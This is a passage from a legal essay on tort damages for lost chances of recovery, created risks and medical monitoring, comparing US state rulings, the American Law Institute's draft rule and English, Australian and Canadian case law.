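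| *Claudet* | 25% | 58% | 57% | 33% of full damages |
| *Cohan* | 30% | 75% | 60% | Nothing for the lost chance, new trial on other harm |
| *Alexander* | 30% | 80% | 63% | Claim allowed |
| *Dickhoff* | 40% | 60% | 33% | Claim allowed |

On these figures, every patient except Jocelyn could meet the preponderance standard if the harm occurred. Cohan could recover nothing in Nebraska for her lost chance while she was well, but the same percentages could support full damages if she had a recurrence and were still allowed to sue.

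### Is risk itself a harm?

Boehm and Anderson describe a reduced chance of survival as something a patient has already suffered. Legal scholars disagree about whether that is literally true. Glen Robinson argued in 1985 for making defendants pay for the risks they create, and in 1999 Andrew Klein proposed a model for claims based on enhanced risk. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that a person's chance of avoiding injury is part of her welfare, so anyone who reduces it leaves her worse off, even if the injury never comes. A New Jersey judge, Alan Handler, had made a more practical argument in a 1987 case about contaminated wells. He wrote that nobody in her right mind would trade places with the plaintiffs, and that a person would want a considerable sum before agreeing to.

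John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argued in 2002 that carelessness becomes a tort only when it injures someone. Until then it is an unrealized tort, and nobody has a claim, however dangerous the conduct was. Sandy Steel, a legal philosopher at Oxford, is skeptical of treating a chance as valuable in itself. On this view, people care about the chance of avoiding an injury because they care about the injury, so someone who is put at risk but never injured has lost nothing.

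A shot that misses is a good test of the two positions. A man fires at a sleeping woman from a distance, with a 10% chance of hitting her. He misses, and she never finds out. Beforehand, she would have paid a great deal to prevent the shot, which supports Finkelstein. Afterward, her health, income and lifespan are unchanged, so it is hard to say what loss damages would make up for. If she had been awake and seen the gun, she could sue for assault, but the injury would be her fear. The state can prosecute the man for the attempt without showing that she lost anything.

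The skeptics have the stronger argument about this example, but it does not settle the case of a patient who is still at risk. Dillon has to decide whether to have dangerous surgery and how to plan for an illness that may never come. Her claim is strongest while the outcome is unknown, and it would be much weaker if she had lived out her life without an infection. A near miss resembles the shot that missed, because the danger has passed without causing harm. Weil avoids part of this difficulty by asking for punitive damages, which do not depend on showing that the people in danger suffered a loss.

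The way courts calculate damages also counts against treating risk as a separate harm. Under Connecticut's standard instruction, written after *Petriello*, jurors multiply the damages for the future complication by its probability, so the award is based entirely on the complication. If the risk were harmful in its own right, a patient who developed a blockage should collect for the blockage and again for having been at risk of it. The multiplication makes more sense as an estimate of a future loss, which the court has to make early because the plaintiff can't sue again later. That reading also reconciles *Dillon* with *Berry*, since in *Berry* there was no injury whose consequences the court could estimate.

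Treating risk as a harm also invites claims from everyone a speeding driver endangered, as Simons warned. Suppose a company sends a truck with bad brakes through a town of 50,000 people and adds a one-in-100,000 risk of death for each of them. If a life is valued at $1 million, each resident has a claim for $10, and together the claims total $500,000.

Boehm expected "basic economics" to deter lawsuits over very small risks, and nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $10. But one lawyer can bring a class action for the whole town, as the lawyers in *Berry* tried to do for much of Chicago. Anderson's exclusion of token losses would stop the class action, because each resident's loss is tiny. A court applying it would also disregard the truck's total expected harm, which is half a death, the same as when one patient faces a 50% risk of dying.

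A court that compensates patients but not the townspeople therefore needs another reason to treat them differently. One such reason is Marshall's point that doctors undertake to improve their patients' chances. Pressman's proposal avoids the problem because it compensates only people who have suffered the harm.

### Suing early or waiting

Much of the pressure to pay for a risk comes from the rule of single recovery. A plaintiff gets one lawsuit and one lump sum for all the consequences of a tort, past and future. Illinois applied the rule to malpractice as early as 1873. Neither the patient nor the doctor can reopen the award if it turns out to be too small or too large.

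A plaintiff who waits for the harm to happen may miss the limitation period, the deadline for suing. Connecticut required Petriello to sue within three years of the operation. Under the traditional rule, she would have received nothing at trial for a 16% risk of blockage, and nothing for the blockage itself if it had come in the tenth year. In Indiana the time to sue for malpractice also runs from the negligent act. The state's constitution protects patients who could not have known about their claims in time, but Alexander did know, so Boehm feared that she could lose the right to sue at all if she waited for a relapse.

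Jocelyn Dickhoff's cancer returned in 2010, shortly before the scheduled trial, which the judge postponed partly because her condition was changing. Part of the predicted harm had now happened, and her parents could claim the cost of treating it, based on their expert's opinion that a prompt diagnosis would have made a recurrence unlikely. Her chance of survival was still uncertain when the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in May 2013. Less than six weeks later, MPR News' *Minn. girl with cancer dies; was at center of Supreme Court ruling* (2013) reported her death at the age of seven.

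Suing early instead of waiting can greatly change the award. The next table uses the risks from *Claudet* and *Dickhoff* and assumes full damages of $1 million for a death. For families who wait, it shows the average award, counting patients who survive and receive nothing.

| When the case is decided, and how | *Claudet* risks (25% to 58%) | *Dickhoff* risks (40% to 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome, by subtraction | $330,000 | $200,000 |
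| After the outcome, under the preponderance standard | $580,000 | $0 |
| After the outcome, by subtraction | $191,400 | $120,000 |
| After the outcome, by the ratio method | $330,000 | $200,000 |

The first and last rows match because the patient has a probability C of dying, and her family would then receive (C − B)/C of full damages:

C × (C − B)/C = C − B

Subtraction before the outcome and the ratio method afterward therefore cost the doctor the same amount on average, which is the expected harm from the negligence. This supports Simons's choice of method at each stage, but the two awards aren't equally good for the patient. An early award gives her money while she is alive to use it, but if she dies, her family has received much less than the value of her life. A patient with the *Claudet* risks could gain on average by waiting, if her family could then collect full damages. A patient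 with Jocelyn's risks would lose by waiting unless the court used the ratio method.

Weil can make a similar argument from timing, since nobody could collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe. But a court that pays Petriello early is estimating what may still happen to her, whereas after a near miss the outcome is already known.

Courts can also reduce the pressure to sue early by allowing a second lawsuit. Boehm cites a California case in which a man had side effects from a drug and sued 16 years later, when he developed cataracts. *Wilson v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 federal decision that both *Petriello* and *Dillon* quote as a statement of the traditional rule, took this approach to asbestos. An insulation worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer, five years after learning that he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The court held that the time limit for suing over the cancer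 had not begun with the earlier diagnosis. Requiring a future disease to be probable is less harsh if the plaintiff can sue again when the disease appears.

Suing twice costs more than suing once, and the plaintiff must live with the risk in the meantime without compensation. The second suit may also come too late. In the New Jersey case about contaminated wells, the court promised that residents who later fell ill could still sue, but recognized that after so many years they might be unable to prove what had made them ill.

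## Why do some courts pay for medical monitoring but not for the risk itself?

The New Jersey wells were in Jackson Township, which opened a landfill in 1972. The state permit did not allow liquid industrial waste, but the township did not monitor what people dumped, and chemicals seeped into the groundwater. In November 1978 the local health board warned residents not to drink from their wells. Residents went 20 months without running water and relied mostly on water the township delivered in barrels weighing more than 100 pounds each.

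None of the 339 residents who sued sought damages for an illness. Their toxicologist, Joseph Highland, testified that four of the 12 chemicals in the wells were known to cause cancer and that the residents' risk had gone up, but he could not say by how much. Nobody knew how the chemicals acted in combination, and there were no cancer data for at least six of them. A physician, Susan Daum, testified that the residents needed annual examinations, and she listed the tests and priced each one. The trial judge dismissed the claim for the added risk, but the jury awarded $8,204,500 for the tests, or about $24,200 per resident.

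An appeals court struck out the residents' award for medical tests because, without a figure for the added risk, that risk might be "so microscopically small as to be meaningless." The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in an opinion by Justice Gary Stein, restored the money for the tests but agreed that the residents should get nothing for the risk itself (*Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, 1987).

Stein accepted that the added risk was an injury, which Chief Justice Burke would not concede in *Berry*. He was concerned about proof, because the jurors would have had no expert evidence of how likely the diseases were and no guide to turning the risk into money. He also expected many such claims and, because the defendant was a town, gave weight to a state policy of caution about new claims against public bodies. He left open whether residents could recover if an expert testified that a disease was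 reasonably probable.

The tests differed from the risk itself because doctors had advised the residents to spend a specific sum on them. Stein borrowed an example from a 1984 federal case, *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed*. A motorbike rider runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian, who lands on his head. The hospital runs expensive tests and finds nothing wrong. The rider should still pay for the tests, since the pedestrian needed them only because of the collision. In the Lockheed case, the judge had ordered the company to set up a $450,000 fund to examine Vietnamese orphans who had survived a plane crash in 1975.

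Stein called the likelihood of disease "but one element" in deciding whether tests were reasonable, along with the extent of the exposure, the toxicity of the chemicals, the seriousness of the diseases and the value of early diagnosis. He thought annual examinations could be right for a child who had drunk the water for years even if her risk of cancer was only slightly above the national average. He also thought claims for tests could help deter pollution. Residents who fall ill years later may be unable to prove the cause, but a claim for tests makes the polluter pay while the link between the dumping and the exposure is still easy to prove.

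New Jersey judges kept claims for monitoring and for risk separate even when the plaintiff already had a medical condition. In *Mauro v. Owens Corning*, an asbestos case, the trial judge let the jury consider a 47-year-old man's current condition, his distress and the cost of medical tests, but did not let it put a value on his risk of cancer. The jury awarded him $7,500 in total.

### A threshold instead of a multiplier

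In an increased-risk claim like Ann Petriello's, the jury multiplies the probability of the harm by its cost. In a monitoring claim, the probability helps determine whether the tests are reasonable, and the award is the price of the tests.

Michael Buckley's case illustrates the difference. He was a railroad pipefitter whose work covered him with asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. He had no sign of disease, but one of his experts thought the asbestos had added between 1% and 5% to his risk of death. He asked for $950 a year for 36 years of checkups, or $34,200 before any discount for early payment. The table compares that sum with what he might have received for the risk itself.

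| | Added risk of 1% | Added risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Increased-risk award if a death is valued at $1 million | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Increased-risk award if a death is valued at $10 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring award | $34,200 | $34,200 |

If a 1% risk is enough to justify the checkups, the court does not have to choose a figure within the expert's range or put a value on Buckley's life. A mistake about the probability can cost either side no more than $34,200. But the award is still all-or-nothing, so a worker whose risk falls just short of justifying the checkups gets no money for them.

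A court that finds a risk too speculative to price can still make the defendant pay more for monitoring than it would have paid for the risk. If the added risk of death were 1% and a death were valued at $1 million, an increased-risk award would be $10,000, and Buckley's checkups would cost more than three times that. At the same value for a death, the average monitoring award in Jackson Township would match an added risk of 2.4%, and nobody had shown that the residents' risk was that high.

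A doctor who recommends an annual scan still has to judge whether the chance of catching a disease early justifies the expense and the false alarms. Doctors make that judgment for patients every day, so a court can check the recommendation against ordinary medical practice without having to estimate the risk.

*Ayers* is a less helpful precedent for Weil than it might look. The court made a defendant pay on the strength of a probability that nobody could quantify, but the amount owed did not depend on that probability. The court rejected the claim in which it would have. Weil's formula needs a figure for the probability because it uses the probability as a multiplier.

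### How much added risk is enough?

Most courts that allow monitoring claims require roughly the same things. A 2023 draft by the American Law Institute puts them in five parts, which appear in full in Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*. Victor Schwartz and Christopher Appel belong to the institute but work for a firm that defends companies, and they opposed the draft. In simpler words, the plaintiff must prove that:

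- the defendant exposed her to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm in the future;
- the defendant acted wrongfully, and this caused her need for monitoring;
- tests exist that would find the harm sooner, and finding it sooner would help;
- these tests differ from the ones doctors would recommend without the exposure;
- accepted medical practice treats the tests as reasonably necessary.

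Courts differ most on the risk. Three of the leading decisions range from lenient to strict.

| Decision | Added risk | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Bower v. Westinghouse* (West Virginia, 1999) | An increased risk of a serious disease, with no particular level of quantification | A proven hazardous substance, but no need to show that the disease is treatable |
| *Redland Soccer Club v. Department of the Army* (Pennsylvania, 1997) | A significantly increased risk | A proven hazardous substance, and exposure above normal background levels |
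| *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (Massachusetts, 2009) | A substantially increased risk | Changes in the body at least below the level of the cell, and a treatment that works better if it starts early |

None of these courts named a percentage. The words "significantly" and "substantially" rule out trivial risks, but two judges could draw that line in different places on the same evidence. The other conditions probably exclude more cases than the risk threshold does. For example, a person with a large added risk of an untreatable disease has no claim in Massachusetts, because early detection would not help her, though she might have one in West Virginia.

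### The refusals

In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the federal law letting injured railroad workers sue their employers did not cover the cost of Buckley's checkups. The justices noted that tens of millions of Americans might have had enough contact with some dangerous substance to justify some kind of testing. They feared unlimited liability and a flood of minor claims that would use up money needed by people who were already sick. They also pointed out that many workers already get checkups through an employer's health plan, and that it is hard to separate the extra tests from those that doctors recommend for everyone.

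In *Buckley*, the Court rejected a "full-blown" right to a lump sum, noted that several state courts had limited the remedy, and expressed no view on a more carefully tailored rule. Defense lawyers treat the case as the turning point, and many state judges have relied on it, but the ruling was narrower than they tend to suggest.

Michigan's highest court refused to grant a screening program to people exposed to dioxin in *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005). The judges thought such programs would take resources from patients who needed care more immediately, and that neither the court nor the parties could predict the other consequences. New Hampshire's court held in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023) that exposure to PFOA, an industrial chemical, was not a legal injury if it had so far only raised the risk of disease. Delaware's court reached the same conclusion that year in a case about a gas leak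 from a chemical plant.

The disagreement is clearest in two lawsuits in which smokers with no sign of cancer asked Philip Morris to pay for chest scans. The Massachusetts court allowed the claim in *Donovan*, but New York's highest court rejected it in *Caronia* (2013), reasoning that it was "speculative, at best" whether the smokers would ever fall ill, and that paying for their scans would divert money from people who were already sick.

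The word "speculative" fits a claim for the risk better than a claim for the scans, because a court can establish now whether doctors advise a scan and what it costs, but not whether a smoker will develop cancer. The worry about money is more serious, because if a company can't pay everyone, paying for healthy people's scans may leave less for someone with cancer. This is a good reason to refuse to pay for scans when the defendant is close to bankruptcy, but not when it can easily afford both.

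Some of the other objections apply only to lump sums. Healthy people who receive $34,200 for checkups may spend it on something else, and those with insurance may be paid twice. To solve both problems, Stein adopted an idea the township had suggested on appeal: a court can set up a fund that pays for tests only when people have them, minus whatever insurance covers. He made this the general rule for future cases against public bodies, but let the Jackson residents keep their lump sums because nobody had raised the idea at trial.

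Colorado's first appellate ruling on the question came on October 30, 2025, in *Smith v. Terumo*. A resident had sued over chemical emissions from a factory. According to Dechert, a law firm that represents defendants, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that nobody can sue over an increased risk of illness alone. Absorbing the chemical was not enough unless it had changed the structure or function of the plaintiff's body. The judges also rejected an argument close to the one that succeeded in *Ayers*, that the cost of tests is itself an economic injury.

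### Counting the states

The American Law Institute's 2024 draft lists 16 states and the District of Columbia that allow or appear to allow medical monitoring claims without a present physical injury, and 19 states that reject or appear to reject them. But John Beisner, a member of the institute's governing council who opposed the rule, counted 28 states against it.

The two counts differ partly because they define acceptance differently. The institute counts Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York as allowing these claims, but notes that the plaintiff must show physical damage or toxins in the body, even if too slight to cause symptoms. Beisner counts all three as refusing, because a plaintiff with no physical change would lose. New York is hard to classify because some lower courts there still award monitoring costs after *Caronia* when the plaintiff has proved another tort.

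The case against monitoring also relies on predictions of state law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which Appel helped to write, business groups asked Georgia's highest court to reject monitoring claims. For Arkansas, Iowa and Oklahoma, all on Beisner's list, the brief cites federal trial courts, which can only predict what a state's own judges would decide. Such predictions can be wrong. In 1991 a federal court said Colorado would probably recognize monitoring claims, but 34 years later the state's judges refused. The brief also cites a 2001 Nevada decision against monitoring but omits *Sadler v. PacifiCare* (2014), in which the same court allowed it.

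Even so, the defense lawyers are right about the trend. Since *Buckley*, the highest courts of at least nine states have refused to award monitoring costs without a present injury. The highest courts of West Virginia, Missouri, Massachusetts, Maryland and Nevada have allowed them in some form. Illinois, New Hampshire and Delaware all refused them in rulings between 2020 and 2023.

### Georgia postpones the question

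In September 2024 a fire at the Bio-Lab chemical plant east of Atlanta released a toxic plume, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents and businesses sued in federal court and asked for a company-funded medical monitoring program, without alleging present physical injury. Georgia had almost no law on the subject, so the federal judge asked the state's highest court whether state law allowed such a program.

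The Supreme Court of Georgia answered in August 2026, in *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (2026). Justice Bethel told the federal judge to proceed in two steps, rather than saying yes or no. First, the plaintiffs must show an injury that the law recognizes. It need not be physical, and an invasion of property rights counts even if it did no measurable damage. Second, they must meet the usual conditions for an injunction, the court order they were seeking. Money damages must be inadequate, and any harm they want to prevent must be imminent.

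Smoke drifting onto someone's land might satisfy the first step, since the plaintiffs also claim trespass. The second step looks harder to satisfy if the threatened harm is a cancer that could take decades to develop. The plaintiffs could reply that they need the tests now, but Bethel does not indicate whether that would be enough.

Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026), an advisory for companies, describes the two steps accurately but leaves out Bethel's view that federal law probably governs the form of any injunction. On that view, if the plaintiffs get through both steps, the federal judge could order a monitoring program even though no Georgia precedent provides for one.

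### Legislatures

States have both expanded and restricted monitoring claims. A 2022 Vermont statute lets people without a present illness sue for medical monitoring if the owner or operator of a large facility released a toxic substance. They have to prove that the exposure increased their risk of disease and made tests medically necessary, but not that they will probably fall ill. Louisiana's highest court allowed monitoring claims in 1998, but the legislature then amended the civil code to require an injury that has already appeared. New Jersey's highest court narrowed *Ayers* in a 2008 case about the painkiller Vioxx, holding that the state's product liability statute does not cover monitoring for people with no visible injury.

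A legislature can decide which defendants should pay, as Vermont did by singling out large facilities, and can set up a fund in advance, both of which are difficult for a court. Stein invited lawmakers to take over the problem of compensating people endangered by exposure.

### The American Law Institute's rule

The institute began work on a monitoring rule in 2019, for the last volume of its current Restatement of tort law. The first draft, in February 2020, would have allowed recovery without present bodily harm if the defendant had wrongfully created a significant risk of serious harm and the tests were reasonable and necessary. The plaintiff also had to be someone who would pay for the tests if she could afford them. Finally, the defendant's liability could not be "indeterminate", a condition meant to address the fear in *Buckley* of unlimited claims.

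No court had ever imposed that last condition, as the law professors drafting the rule conceded, and they eventually dropped it. But a comment in the 2023 draft still lets courts refuse monitoring if the cost would be virtually unlimited or would endanger payment to people who later fall ill. The same draft made court-run funds the norm and allowed lump sums only in exceptional circumstances.

The defense lawyer James Beck objected that an example in the 2021 draft would let 1,000 people sue for tests when only seven would ever get the disease. At the Jackson Township average of $24,200 each, those tests would cost $24.2 million, or about $3.5 million for each person who falls ill. That is more than the $1 million value courts might put on a death, but less than the roughly $10 million regulators use. The tests would not save all seven people, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how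 much early treatment helps. The third condition in the 2023 draft therefore matters as much as the size of the risk.

Like *Bower*, the 2023 comments don't require the risk to be quantified to any particular level, but they treat even a doubling or tripling as insignificant if the probability remains minuscule. The drafters considered a chemical that raises a person's risk of cancer from 0.8% to 2% to be well above the threshold. That example is consistent with the comment, although Schwartz and Appel think it undercuts it, because an extra 1.2 percentage points means 12 more cancers for every 1,000 people. Under the comment, a plaintiff can't rely on the ratio alone. If a factory tripled a risk from one in a million to three in a million, its neighbors would have no claim.

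The American Law Institute lists four proposed changes that members voted down at its 2023 meeting. One would have required a present physical injury, and another would have replaced the rule with a description of each state's law. Members ran out of time to vote on the rule itself. The institute's *Daily Update* (2024) reports that a last attempt to replace the text failed on May 20, 2024, and that members then approved the draft containing the rule.

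The 2024 text applies to people facing a "significantly increased risk of a particular serious future bodily harm." The 2023 version did not include the word "particular", and its addition suggests that a plaintiff must identify the disease she fears. Schwartz and Appel thought the revisions tightened the language without changing the substance. According to the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2025), members approved the whole volume in May 2025, and the approved drafts are the institute's official position until the official text appears. Georgia's judges were still citing the 2024 draft in August 2026.

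The rule covers more kinds of conduct than the case law it draws on. Pennsylvania and West Virginia require exposure to a proven hazardous substance, but under the 2023 comments any wrongful conduct that creates the necessary risk qualifies. Beck's survey of the states found that only Nevada already allows monitoring for uninjured people outside toxic-exposure cases.

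## How do courts outside the United States treat lost chances and created risks?

English courts have awarded damages for some lost chances since 1911, but they refuse to do so for a patient's lost chance of recovery. In the 1911 case, *Chaplin v Hicks*, newspaper readers chose 50 finalists in a beauty contest, and the actor and theater manager Seymour Hicks was to interview them and give 12 of them stage jobs. One finalist, Miss Chaplin, did not hear about her interview in time. If all the finalists had equal prospects, she had a 24% chance of a job, so she probably would not have got one. She received £100 in damages. The jobs lasted three years and paid £4 a week on average, or £624 in all, and 24% of that is about £150. A jury could reasonably award less because the winners had to work for their pay.

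Judges later took the same approach to careless lawyers. The claims over lost lawsuits that worried the Texas court in *Kramer* have been possible in England since at least 1958, when a court allowed damages against a solicitor who had missed the deadline for starting a case.

*Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995) concerned a lost chance of a better bargain. A retailer bought a group of shops, and its solicitors failed to warn it that the contract left it exposed to liabilities on old leases. The Court of Appeal required the retailer to prove that, with proper advice, it would probably have asked the seller for protection, but it had to show only a substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. The judges left the size of that chance, which could be anything from barely substantial to nearly certain, to be decided when damages were assessed.

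### Hotson and Gregg

The claimant in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) was a schoolboy who broke his hip falling from a tree. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and the joint was permanently damaged because its blood supply had failed. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall alone had made the damage inevitable. The missed diagnosis had therefore deprived the boy of a 25% chance of avoiding it, and the judge awarded him £11,500, a quarter of full damages.

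The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously reversed the award. It treated whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint as a question of past fact, and found that they probably had not. On this reasoning, Hotson had no chance left to lose when he reached the hospital.

Nobody could identify a similar fact in Malcolm Gregg's case. In November 1994 he showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was a lymphoma, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. The trial judge found, according to the summary in the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords ruled against him by three votes to two.

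Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that a doctor's duty to patients with poor odds would be "hollow" if they could never recover damages. He complained that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could win compensation, while a patient whose chance fell from 40% to nothing could not. The rule as he described it is even odder than he suggested, because it compensates the family with the weaker evidence of causation. Negligence causes a third of the deaths among patients whose chance falls from 60% to 40%, as in *Dickhoff*, but 40% of the deaths among those whose chance falls from 40% to nothing.

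Lord Hoffmann replied for the majority that Gregg's illness had a definite cause, even if doctors could not identify it. When nobody knows the cause of a harm, the burden of proof decides the case, and Gregg bore that burden. Lord Hoffmann also feared large costs for insurers and the National Health Service, and thought such a big change was a matter for Parliament.

Gregg's lawyers had suggested limiting such claims to patients with a physical injury. Gregg had one, since his cancer had spread during the delay. Lord Hoffmann called this limit artificial. He borrowed the law professor Jane Stapleton's word "hook" for an injury on which a plaintiff hangs a claim for other damage that the injury did not cause. The word would also fit the illness of the participants in Weil's clinical trial.

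Baroness Hale was more worried about how claims for lost chances could coexist with claims for the injury itself. Suppose a leg is worth £100,000. A patient who loses it after a doctor destroys a 90% chance of saving it now receives the full £100,000, and a patient who had a 20% chance receives nothing. If courts paid for chances, the two patients would receive £90,000 and £20,000 respectively. If claimants could choose the approach that paid more, they would receive £100,000 and £20,000, which is the imbalance that the *Fennell* court noted in American awards. Hale thought fairness would require letting defendants choose as well, which would reduce the awards of most people who now win. Pressman is willing to accept that result, but Hale was not.

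### How Gregg's odds changed

Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords heard his case, more than eight years after his treatment began. By then, estimates of his chance of long-term survival had changed considerably.

| Date | Estimated chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, if treated promptly | 42% | An expert's model of 100 patients with his type of lymphoma |
| 1998, after a relapse | 10% to 15% | His own medical history |
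| 2001, at trial | 20% to 30% | Three more years of survival |
| At the final appeal | Possibly above 42% | Another three years without a relapse |

The difference between the accepted figures of 42% and 25% does not measure the effect of the delay because, as Lord Phillips pointed out, they came from different rows of a table. The 42% describes a mixed group of patients at diagnosis, while the 25% is the midpoint of an estimate for one man who had relapsed and then outlived his prognosis.

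Other estimates of Gregg's loss differed. When asked directly about the delay, the expert thought it had cut Gregg's chance from about 30% to about 10%, a loss of 20 percentage points. The trial judge also found a loss of 20 points, but by roughly halving an assumed chance of 45%. Gregg's lawyers argued that he belonged with the 59 patients in the model who reached complete remission, because he had done so at one point. Of those patients, 42 survived, which by the lawyers' rounding gave him a 72% chance with prompt treatment and a loss of 47 points. Lord Phillips suspected that the true loss was close to zero, and that the delay had made Gregg's cure more painful without preventing it.

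He concluded that courts should not award damages for a reduced chance of cure while the outcome is unknown, but left open whether they might once the patient has suffered the bad outcome. Hale had the same difficulty, since Gregg had "turned out to be one of the successful minority at each milestone."

Whether the patient's survival should matter depends on what he was suing for. It is irrelevant if the injury was the reduction in his chance on the day of the mistake, but if the injury was a shortened life, each year he lived weakened his claim. Lord Phillips and Baroness Hale plainly treated the shortened life as the injury. A judge who reasoned like them would also ask why Weil's formula ignores the fact that no catastrophe followed.

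### Why money but not health?

Lord Hoffmann explained cases like *Allied Maples* partly on philosophical grounds. The law treats human choices as free, so a court can regard what another person would have done as undetermined, whereas a disease follows physical causes. He also observed that a chance of financial gain can resemble property, as a lottery ticket does. But he admitted that the distinctions in these cases rest on policy.

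Hale relied on the academic Tony Weir's argument that losing a chance of money is like losing a smaller sum, but losing a chance of keeping a leg is nothing like losing a leg. Lord Nicholls thought it would be a disgrace for the law to protect a financial opportunity but not a chance of staying alive.

Weir's point explains why a lost financial chance is easier to value, but it does less to explain why a lost medical chance should be worth nothing, especially when much of the claim is for lost earnings. Lord Hoffmann's appeal to free choice also does not easily explain the careless solicitor cases. The client can recover for the lost chance of winning a lawsuit even if the result would have depended on whether a traffic light was red, which is as much a fixed fact as the state of Hotson's blood vessels.

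### Asbestos and the price of a created risk

English judges have made one large exception for bodily harm. Mesothelioma, the cancer in the American *Wilson* case, may begin with a change in a single cell, and a worker who breathed asbestos at several jobs cannot show which employer's dust was responsible. Under the ordinary rule, every employer would escape liability. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such workers to sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk of the disease. One of its reasons was that an employer could otherwise avoid mesothelioma claims by hiring only people other employers had already exposed to asbestos.

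In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered how much each employer owed. Mr. Barker had breathed asbestos for six weeks at one company in 1958, for about six months at another in 1962, and later for short periods while self-employed. The first company was insolvent. Lord Hoffmann held that the damage each employer had done was to create a risk, so each should pay according to its share of the total risk. He compared the employers to people holding different numbers of tickets in a raffle.

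This is the same as the ratio method. Suppose a man's total risk was 10 in 1,000, and one employer's dust accounted for 2 of the 10. That employer owes a fifth of full damages, rather than the 0.2% it would owe under subtraction.

In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann described the risk as the damage but allowed a claim only if the worker had developed the disease. Lord Scott agreed that someone who stays healthy cannot sue for having been at risk. *Barker* therefore resembles the American cases in which courts define the injury as a lost chance but allow a claim only after the patient dies.

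The ruling was expensive for victims. Another of the dead men, Mr. Patterson, had worked for four employers, and the two insolvent ones accounted for 83.22% of his exposure. If full damages were £200,000, his family could collect only £33,560 from the other two. Medical Law Monitor reported that trade unions were dismayed and that the government responded by adding a last-minute provision to a bill before Parliament. The bill became law on July 25, 2006, less than three months after the decision.

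Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each negligent employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma, though an employer that pays can seek contributions from the others. Under *Barker*, victims would have had to trace every employer and bear the loss if one was insolvent, according to the official notes to the statute, the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Compensation Act 2006* (2006). Parliament changed who bears the cost of missing defendants but left the House of Lords' theory of risk alone. That theory still applies to lung cancer caused by asbestos, which the statute does not cover. In a 2016 case reported by At Work Partnership, the Court of Appeal made each employer pay only its own share. The six employers sued were responsible for 35.2% of the exposure, so the family received £61,600 of a claim valued at £175,000.

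In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable for full damages after it had added a risk of roughly four in a million. A woman who had worked in the employer's factory office died of mesothelioma. Her background risk from asbestos in the general air was about 24 in a million, and the factory's dust had raised it to about 28.4 in a million. The probability that the factory caused her disease was therefore about 15%, but the court refused to apply the doubling rule. However, the woman had already died of a disease that asbestos is known to cause, so nobody had to estimate whether such harm could happen.

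### Scars without symptoms

The House of Lords confirmed in 2007 that claimants must show harm, in a group of cases usually called *Rothwell*. The claimants had pleural plaques, patches of scarring on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques show that someone has breathed asbestos, but they rarely cause symptoms and do not turn into cancer. The men were also at risk of serious asbestos diseases and were anxious about it, and one had become clinically depressed.

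All of them lost. The judges held that a harmless scar is not an injury, and that neither a risk of future illness nor worry about it can support a claim. The men had argued that the scars, the risk and the anxiety together amounted to an injury, even if none did alone. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, Lord Scott rejected this argument, comparing it to adding noughts. *Risk and Anxiety* (2008), an article on the case, describes the decision as part of a restrictive approach to damage that extends well beyond asbestos.

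If the scars had caused symptoms, the men could also have claimed for the risk and the anxiety. Lord Nicholls noted in *Gregg* that English courts routinely compensate someone with a head injury for a 20% risk of epilepsy. Illinois reached the same rule through *Dillon* and *Berry*. English courts can also award provisional damages for the present injury and let the claimant return for more if a specified complication develops, an option the court in *Petriello* did not have. They therefore don't always have to price the risk in advance.

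In 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed a statute that lets people with pleural plaques sue, though *Rothwell* still bars their claims in England. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court limited *Rothwell* in a case about factory workers who had become sensitized to platinum salts. They had no symptoms as long as they avoided platinum, but they could no longer do their jobs safely. The court held that this was an injury because the change in their bodies had already left them worse off by restricting the work they could do, whatever happened later.

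### Australia, Canada and France

The High Court of Australia refused to award damages for a lost medical chance in *Tabet v Gett* (2010). Reema Tabet was six when she went into a hospital in 1991 with headaches and vomiting. Her doctor should have ordered a brain scan a day earlier than he did, and it would have revealed a tumor. The trial judge found that the delay had cost her a 40% chance of avoiding part of her brain damage, but an appeals court thought the evidence supported 15% at most. The High Court held that she had to prove that the delay had probably caused the damage itself. Lower courts in New South Wales had awarded damages for such chances, including to a woman whose spine fractured after a doctor mismanaged her steroids, but *Tabet* ended that practice. In 1994, the High Court had allowed damages for the loss of a business deal that had less than an even chance of going through.

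Canada's leading case, *Laferrière v Lawson* (1991), came from Quebec, whose private law descends from France's. A doctor did not tell a patient in 1971 that a lump in her breast was cancerous. She found out in 1975 and died three years later. Earlier treatment would have improved her chances but was not likely to have prolonged her life. Justice Gonthier rejected damages for the lost chance, refusing to treat a disease like the "diffuse elements of pure chance" that decide a lottery. He allowed damages for her distress at learning the truth so late and for the better quality of life that earlier care would have given her.

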